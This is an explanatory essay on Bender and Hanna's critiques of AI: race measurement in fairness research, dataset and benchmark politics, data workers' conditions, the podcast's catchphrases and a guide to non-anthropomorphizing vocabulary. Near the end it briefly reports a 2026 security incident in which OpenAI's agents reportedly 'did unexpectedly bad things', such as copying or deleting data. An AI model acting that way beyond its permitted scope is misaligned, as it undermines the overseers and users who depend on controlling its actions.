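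*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) uses an invented lender to show that the choice can change a fairness measurement a good deal. US law generally bars lenders from requiring applicants for car loans or credit cards to state their race, so regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses. The invented lender approves all applicants with a high income and none with a low one.

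| Neighborhood | Applicants of race A | Applicants of race B | Approved |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| High-income | 70 | 30 | All |
| Low-income | 30 | 70 | None |

The lender approves 70 of the 100 applicants of race A and 30 of the 100 of race B, a gap of 40 percentage points. An investigator who knows only where people live might assign everyone the majority race of their neighborhood. All 100 people in the high-income area, all of whom the lender approves, would then count as A, and all 100 in the low-income area, none of whom it approves, would count as B. The measured gap would be 100 points, although the lender's decisions are the same.

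Mistakes in inferring people's race can also hide a real skew in who sees an advertisement. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) works through one such case.

Chen and colleagues treat the difference as an error because they assume each applicant has a true race. Hanna argues that if a loan officer rejects people on sight, the race that matters is the one the officer sees, and the applicant's own answer may be the misleading one.

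The method of recording race does not always matter so much. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Kidney Transplantation Research* compared patients' own descriptions with their medical providers' perceptions. The two agreed almost perfectly for Asian, Black and White patients but less well for Hispanic and Pacific Islander patients. Researchers can tell whether the method matters only if they report how they recorded race, and few do. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examined 60 papers from the field's main conference and found that few explained their choice of racial categories and even fewer justified it.

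Hanna and colleagues want researchers to keep studying race, since discrimination continues whether or not anyone records it. They recommend collecting several measures of race where possible, and sometimes studying racist practices directly. In one survey of thirteen US jurisdictions, nine had predictive policing systems that had used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal conduct.

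### Who decides what a dataset is for?

In *Bringing the People Back In* (2020), Denton, Hanna and colleagues ask the same kind of question about datasets in general. They call datasets infrastructure because researchers build on them and, once the datasets work, stop noticing the choices behind them. They warn that the usual remedy for a biased dataset, adding data about the people it leaves out, can mean collecting still more from people already under heavy surveillance. They propose studying how dataset makers explain their decisions, how a dataset came about and became an authority, and how people in the field work with data day to day.

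That paper was a plan, and Hanna and her collaborators later carried out parts of it. For *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna gathered about 500 computer vision datasets and analyzed the publications describing 114 of them. The people who made the datasets tended to value efficiency over care and universal categories over local context. They presented their judgments as impartial without considering their own position, and treated building models as more important than building data. This method can miss care that a researcher took but didn't write down.

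*On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*, a 2021 history of ImageNet by Denton, Hanna and others, examines how ImageNet's creators wrote about the dataset. The creators assumed that more data was better and that a computer could settle what a picture means, and they kept much of the labeling work out of view. An essay in Logic magazine calls ImageNet perhaps the most important benchmark in AI and says such choices matter outside research because benchmarks influence which methods companies adopt. Uber had most likely used several of its own benchmarks to test the software of the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona.

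*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), by Bernard Koch, Hanna and two others, tracked which datasets researchers used between 2015 and 2020. Researchers working on a given task increasingly relied on the same few datasets, many of which came from other tasks, though this was less true of language research. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use. A few universities and companies were thus deciding what most of the field would count as progress.

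In *Against Scale* (2020), Hanna and the sociologist Tina Park make a more general diagnosis, blaming "scale thinking", the belief that a good system is one that can grow without changing its basic design. A designer who thinks this way has to treat users as interchangeable and reduce their problems to things a computer can count. Hanna and Park prefer mutual aid networks, in which neighbors help each other directly and the arrangements change with the people involved. Their essay is more persuasive about what growth leaves out than about their alternative, since a network that depends on people knowing each other is hard to extend to a billion strangers.

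### Grover's museum

The two papers Hanna wrote with Bender bring these concerns together. One case in *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) is a set of medical records that researchers gathered from a Native American community in Arizona to study diabetes. Programmers later used the records as a standard exercise, a use very different from anything the community had agreed to. The survey also cites a 2018 essay, co-written by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, on claims that software can detect sexual orientation from a photograph. A later essay by Agüera y Arcas prompted the show.

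"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" takes its title from a 1974 Sesame Street picture book. Grover, a blue monster, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. He walks through rooms for things found on walls, things in the sky and things that can tickle you. Near the end he wonders whether he has seen everything, and finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

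Raji, Bender, Hanna and their co-authors compare the museum to benchmarks that researchers had treated as measures of general ability, such as ImageNet and GLUE, a set of English language tests. A test can measure more than performance on its own items if those items are a fair sample of some larger set. A driving examiner can list the situations a driver will meet and sample from them. Nobody can list everything an intelligent system might have to do, so nobody can say whether a test of general ability samples it fairly. Adding more items doesn't help, because a bigger test, like a bigger museum, still leaves things out. Raji and her co-authors don't object to tests of a specific, well-defined task.

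Some evaluators now set open-ended tasks, such as writing a report or a working program, and have experts grade the results. These tests weaken the objection because they require finished work that someone can use, though they are still finite, and whoever designs one chooses which kinds of work to include. But the objection limits only what a score can prove about general ability, and doesn't show that the ability is missing. When a system solves a problem that had been open for decades, the problem was not an item on a benchmark, so nobody has to ask what it was a sample of. A long enough run of such results in unrelated fields would be better evidence of breadth than any score, and Grover's museum is no reason to dismiss it.

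### The people who label the data

Tens of thousands of people labeled ImageNet's pictures through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays small sums for short tasks. Hanna's history of the project centers on these workers.

Their working conditions also affect the data. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist who later joined DAIR, studied two labeling companies with colleagues for a 2020 paper, *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*. They found that clients and managers decided what the categories meant and workers had little room to disagree, although engineers often blame bad labels on individual workers' prejudices. Miceli, Hanna and others then wrote a 2021 paper about documenting such decisions. The Lamarr Institute's *Data Annotation for Computer Vision*, which lists both papers, says this documentation matters because nobody can understand the assumptions a vision system reproduces without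 knowing how people labeled its dataset.

Miceli went on to lead the Data Workers' Inquiry, which DAIR runs with two institutions in Berlin. The inquiry adapts a questionnaire that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880. It began in 2024 with fifteen data workers in countries including Kenya, Venezuela and Germany. They chose their own questions and published essays, films and comics about their workplaces. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, who had moderated Facebook content in Nairobi, interviewed colleagues who had developed trauma and drug dependence after watching violent videos at work. Such testimony is good evidence that these conditions exist, but not of how common they are.

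Pay now varies widely. Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and grade training material, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a survey of 160 American data workers by the Communications Workers of America and the nonprofit TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour. The median respondent worked 29 hours a week, which at that wage comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter of the respondents relied on public assistance. The sample is small, and a union that wants to organize these workers helped run the survey.

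## How did the research become the show's vocabulary?

Most listeners encounter this research as catchphrases. When a viewer asked what a birthday cake for the podcast would look like, Bender wanted the catchphrases, including "mathy maths", around the sides. Each of these jokes condenses an argument from the papers, some more faithfully than others.

### Where the phrases come from

*Synthetic text extruding machine* is the hosts' name for a language model used for writing. It restates the claim that nobody means anything by the text. Bender (2024) used a plainer version, "synthetic text generating machines", in a summary of the Stochastic Parrots paper. "Extruding" compares the model to a factory machine that pushes plastic or pasta dough through a shaped hole, producing something with a form but no message. The education blog Curmudgucation (2025) credits this use of "extrude" to Bender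 and Hanna. Its author had avoided the word because using it felt like theft, and wrote a post to acknowledge where it came from.

Bender used the phrase in the third-anniversary episode, when a listener asked her and Hanna whether small language models are more ethical. She said that a small model trained on known data, from people who had agreed to its use and could withdraw, would avoid some of the problems and use less energy. She thought such a model could be fine, provided nobody used it to extrude synthetic text. So Bender objects to a use of the technology, and making the model smaller does not remove that objection.

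*Mathy maths* and *SALAMI* come from Bender's refusal to treat "AI" as one thing. In 2019, Stefano Quintarelli, an Italian technologist and former member of parliament, proposed SALAMI, which stands for Systemic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences. According to Creative Good's *Let's call AI something else* (2025), Quintarelli then asked whether SALAMI will have emotions and whether a person could fall in love with one. *The AI Con* lists both terms as replacements for "AI", but it is unclear who first said "mathy maths". The show's newsletter has used that term in earnest. A December 2025 headline in its archive describes Bernie Sanders as falling for "Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom", after the senator warned that AI could endanger civilization.

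Quintarelli's substitution is funny, but it makes every question sound absurd. "Can a SALAMI find a tumor on a scan?" sounds as silly as the question about love, even though some software can do this. The joke words also keep the category Bender wants to abolish, because someone who replaces "AI" with "mathy maths" throughout an article is still grouping chess programs with chatbots. Naming the specific task avoids this, and Bender and Hanna do so when they discuss automation they approve of, such as the blood-pressure monitor in a doctor's office.

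The phrase *a racist pile of linear algebra* sums up the data critique. It appears in the same list in *The AI Con*, and the wording probably owes something to a 2017 xkcd comic, in which a programmer pours data into a "pile of linear algebra" and stirs until the answers look right. In the anniversary episode, Hanna described a case of such stirring at Google. After the scholar Safiya Noble criticized its results for searches about Black girls, Hanna said, the company forced in results such as the nonprofit Black Girls Code. Hanna called this fix a band-aid. The slogan is much broader than the research behind it. Hanna's papers are about how someone recorded race in a particular dataset and for what purpose, and the answers differ for a lending program and a protein model.

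The show's introduction includes the rule *Always read the footnotes*. Its best-known use came in April 2023, when the hosts criticized in detail "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper by Microsoft researchers about GPT-4 published that year. The paper took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 Wall Street Journal letter signed by 52 academics. The letter defended mainstream IQ research during the controversy over *The Bell Curve* and reported lower average scores for Black Americans than for white Americans. Bender argues that the idea of intelligence as a single number comes from race science. The letter's history doesn't make GPT-4's test results wrong, but it matters because the paper's main claim depends on what "intelligence" means. The rule also applies to the hosts' own side, since the Stochastic Parrots paper relied on a badly inflated energy estimate.

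### Glue on the pizza

In 2024, an AI-generated summary above Google's search results included advice to mix glue into pizza sauce so the cheese would stay on. The advice came from an old joke on Reddit. In the anniversary episode, a parent asked how to talk to a child about language models, and Bender suggested collecting failures like this one.

The example closely fits the distinction between form and meaning. The Reddit poster's communicative intent was to be funny. Google's system repeated the words without that intent, and anyone who read the summary as advice imagined an intent that nobody had. Bender wanted the child to learn that "it's all like this", that companies will say the new version is better when it is the same on the inside, and that when the output isn't stupid, "that's by chance".

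The first half of that is right. The same process produces the good answers and the bad ones, so a single correct answer shows little. But that doesn't mean the good answers are luck. A weather forecast also comes from the same process whether it turns out right or wrong, and people judge it by how often it is right. A child who learns that every version is the same inside has no way to notice if one becomes reliable.

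In the same episode, a listener asked about reports that OpenAI's and Google's systems had solved most or all of the problems at the 2025 ICPC, a programming contest for university students. Hanna said she knew little about the contest. She brought up an earlier claim about a mathematics olympiad, where, as she remembered it, the company had given its system about 10,000 tries at each problem, and she suspected that the training data contained hints. She also pointed to the Grover paper on benchmarks. Bender added that nobody can measure progress toward artificial general intelligence without defining it. Bender's point is still valid, but Hanna was guessing, and hints in the training data would not explain the following year's results, such as the Riemann proof, which was not in anyone's training data.

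Bender used a different argument against Blaise Agüera y Arcas, whose 2022 essay started the show. In a December 2021 essay, he had pointed out that Helen Keller formed concepts without sight or hearing, so no particular sense is necessary. In slides for a talk, Bender (2025) objects that Agüera y Arcas can't show that language models have inner lives or relationships as people do, and that his comparison therefore likens Deafblind people to something plainly not human. This is a fair moral complaint, but it doesn't answer his point about the senses. The 2020 paper offers a more direct reply. Keller's teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other, giving her the kind of grounding the octopus lacked.

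### Whose language, and who reads the output

Hanna's research has produced fewer slogans than Bender's, but it often shapes the hosts' questions. In the anniversary episode, a listener asked how OpenAI would change ChatGPT after a teenager who had used it died by suicide. Hanna expected the company to use filters and human ratings of the model's output. She then asked who would do the rating, which typically falls to data workers in poorer countries. They would have to read the material the company wanted to suppress. Bender agreed that the company had to do something, but objected that every proposed remedy assumes ChatGPT will stay available.

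The same interest in data shaped the Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 episode *Big Tech Colon-AI-lism*, recorded in September 2026. The guest was Keoni Mahelona, the chief technology officer of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds its own language technology. The hype artifact was a paper by Microsoft and the Inter-American Development Bank on how well AI handles Indigenous American languages. The episode contrasted this question of performance with the question of who should control the development. The references include Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga License, named after the Māori idea of guardianship, under which an organization looks after data for a community without owning it. They also include work by the historian Joanna Radin, who traced how diabetes records from Arizona became a programming exercise, a case that Hanna and Bender's survey "Data and its (dis)contents"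 had mentioned six years earlier.

### Wishful mnemonics

The complaint about human words for machines is much older than the show. In programming, a mnemonic is a name that reminds programmers what a part of their code is for. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers were using names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL without showing that the parts deserved them. He called these names *wishful mnemonics*. A researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate, and is the person most likely to be fooled. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. A short 2023 note, *wishful mnemonics*, takes the phrase from a paper by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had revived it as one of several fallacies about AI.

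Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, quote McDermott in support of their own campaign. Nanna Inie, of the IT University of Copenhagen, studies how people use computers. But McDermott's test is more neutral than the show's vocabulary. He wrote that the researcher is begging the question "until proven innocent", which allows that the researcher may turn out to be right. The name G0034 leaves open whether the program understands. "Synthetic text extruding machine" implies that it doesn't, and so could also mislead the people who use the phrase.

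Some newer words are harder to catch than UNDERSTAND because they also have technical definitions. Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026) reprints the abstract of a paper by Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni on what they call strategic polysemy. Terms such as "hallucination" and "agent" have both a narrow technical sense and an everyday human one. A company can benefit from the everyday sense in its advertising, then say it meant the technical one when a critic objects.

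### A guide to rewording

In June 2026 the show's newsletter published a practical guide by Bender and Inie (2026), *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*. They ask writers to notice anthropomorphizing language, find an alternative and make a habit of it. The alternative should describe what people build or use a system to do, and make those people the ones who act. They admit that the results can be longer and a little clunky.

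The guide draws on an academic paper that Inie and Bender wrote with Peter Zukerman. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*, lists its eight categories and many of its suggested replacements:

| Category | Common wording | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | image recognition | image labeling |
| Products of thinking | the model shows bias | the model reflects bias |
| Emotion | the model struggles | none; avoid it |
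| Communication | answer | output |
| Agency | ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
| Human roles | tutor, assistant | a tool or product that people use |
| Names and pronouns | who's right? | is the machine output correct? |
| Biology | the model consumes data | data is used in setting model weights |

The guide's objection to the human roles is partly about work. In a passage that onfocus (2026) quotes, Bender and Inie write that "tutor" and "co-creator" describe what a developer might wish to build, and devalue the people who do those jobs. Bender had reacted the same way on the show when a listener asked about "thought partnering" with chatbots, an idea that people often share with schoolteachers on social media. The phrase nearly gave Bender hives, and Bender asked why the students weren't partners to each other.

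A news report might say, "An insurer's AI assistant decided to reject a patient's claim after misunderstanding her doctor's letter." "Assistant" implies that the software has a job, "decided" that it has a will, and "misunderstanding" that it could have understood the letter. Under the guide's rules, the sentence would become, "An insurer rejected a patient's claim after using software that misclassified her doctor's letter." This version is no longer than the original, and it identifies the insurer as the one that rejected the claim. The reporter will also want to find out whether any employee checked the result, which the first version made easy to forget.

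The rule works less well when no person chose the action. In August 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as the work of successive secret AI "civilizations". *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) reports that the consciousness researcher Anil Seth called this "dangerously misleading". But in his own post Seth wrote that OpenAI's agents "did unexpectedly bad things", which also breaks the guide's rules. Someone investigating such an incident has to say which program did what. It seems reasonable to write that software "copied" or "deleted" something, but not that it "wanted" something, and to say in the next sentence who was running it.

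The hosts also find it hard to avoid describing AI as if it were a person. In their essay, Bender and Inie rule out "make up", "mistakes" and even the idea that a chatbot answers questions. Four months before the essay appeared, Bender told listeners that Google's AI summary "said the thing" about glue.

### Does the wording change what people trust?

Two years before the guide, Inie and Bender had tested its main assumption. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) recruited 954 paid participants through the website Prolific. The researchers invented eight pairs of products, such as two drones or two legal advice programs, and wrote two short pitches for each product, one that used anthropomorphizing language and one that avoided it. Participants saw all eight pairs, with one pitch of each kind randomly assigned to the two products in each pair. They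 then chose the product they would trust more for their own use or the one they thought would give its users better output, and some answered both questions. If the wording made no difference, the products with anthropomorphizing pitches would be chosen half the time.

They won 51% of the choices about both personal use (2,544 of 4,985) and output (2,529 of 4,968). Neither result differed significantly from an even split. With this many choices, an average effect of more than two or three percentage points is unlikely.

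The exceptions included recommendation systems and personal assistants, for which anthropomorphizing pitches did better when people thought of their own use. The pitches for these products used words for thinking in the first of the two studies and words for acting in the second, so the kind of product probably mattered more than the kind of word. For drones, people in the first study preferred the plainer pitch. Participants aged 61 to 65 favored the anthropomorphizing one, but this was probably chance. Inie and colleagues made dozens of comparisons, so a few would look significant by luck, and this effect was confined to one five-year age band.

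In written comments, many participants said they distrusted both products and picked the one that could do less harm, which may explain why the wording had so little influence. One wrote that they would sooner trust AI to transport goods than passengers.

People chose between imaginary products after reading a few lines of text, so the study can't show the effect of years of headlines, or of months of typing to a chatbot that calls itself "I". Some of the products also had human names, such as Judy and Cameron, in every version of the pitch. Still, the test was fair, and the researchers published the result even though they had expected the wording to matter. Bender and Inie are less careful in their 2026 essay, which states flatly that anthropomorphizing language "promotes misplaced trust, over-reliance, and dehumanization".

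The essay does cite research in which people associated the term "artificial intelligence" with greater competence than "decision support systems" or "sophisticated statistical models". This is better evidence for changing the noun than for policing every verb. Glessmer mentions a 2025 finding that how human-like an AI agent seems is a better predictor of adoption than trust is. That finding concerns the product's design, which is up to the company and not the journalists who write about it. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) criticizes research in this area for dwelling on the harms of human-like design and neglecting cases where it might make a system easier to use or help people trust it to the right degree.

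### Ridicule as praxis

Hanna once opened an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 with a sea shanty about a flood of hype, which the show includes in a compilation of its musical interludes. It ends by calling the show's mockery "ridicule as praxis", meaning ridicule as political action. 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna)* borrowed the phrase for an interview about why laughing at technology companies helps keep their claims in check.

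In the anniversary episode, Hanna gave a practical reason for ridicule. She said that parents who forbid chatbots will make them attractive, but that trolling the people who use them is "very effective", because "kids know what's not cool". Bender compared hype to a virus that most people had never been exposed to in 2022, and the show to a vaccine. Neither host claims to have measured the effect, and a podcast with this title presumably attracts people who already doubt AI hype.

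The plainer vocabulary has spread further beyond that audience. On the electronics site Hackaday, List (2026) covered the guide in *How To Talk To A Machine Without Anthropomorphising It*, and Guillaud (2026) presented its proposals to French readers in *Désanthropomorphiser l'IA*. In *AI needs a new vocabulary*, published in an American trade magazine for the news business, Davis urged journalists to change their language for nearly the opposite reason, arguing that human terms can exaggerate the threat from AI.

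A slogan also leaves out the research's qualifications. Bender and Koller wrote in 2020 that BERT had probably learned something about meaning. By 2025 Bender was planning short explainers on "why it is that language models don't understand", as though the matter were settled. She wanted these, and one on "mathy maths", because new listeners three years into the podcast might not know what the hosts meant. The guide handles unfamiliar terms better, because Bender and Inie look for replacements that need no explanation.

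In December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman mocked the term by tweeting, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender thinks he was trying to defuse a description that threatened his sales pitch by suggesting that people do much the same thing as the machine. In reply, she points out that people have long compared themselves to the latest technology. Descartes described the nerves in terms of hydraulic machinery, and Herbert Spencer compared the brain to a piano. This history shows that the comparison with computers follows an old habit, but the comparison could still be correct. The octopus story is a better answer to Altman because the two people on the islands are trying to tell each other something, whatever is going on in their brains.
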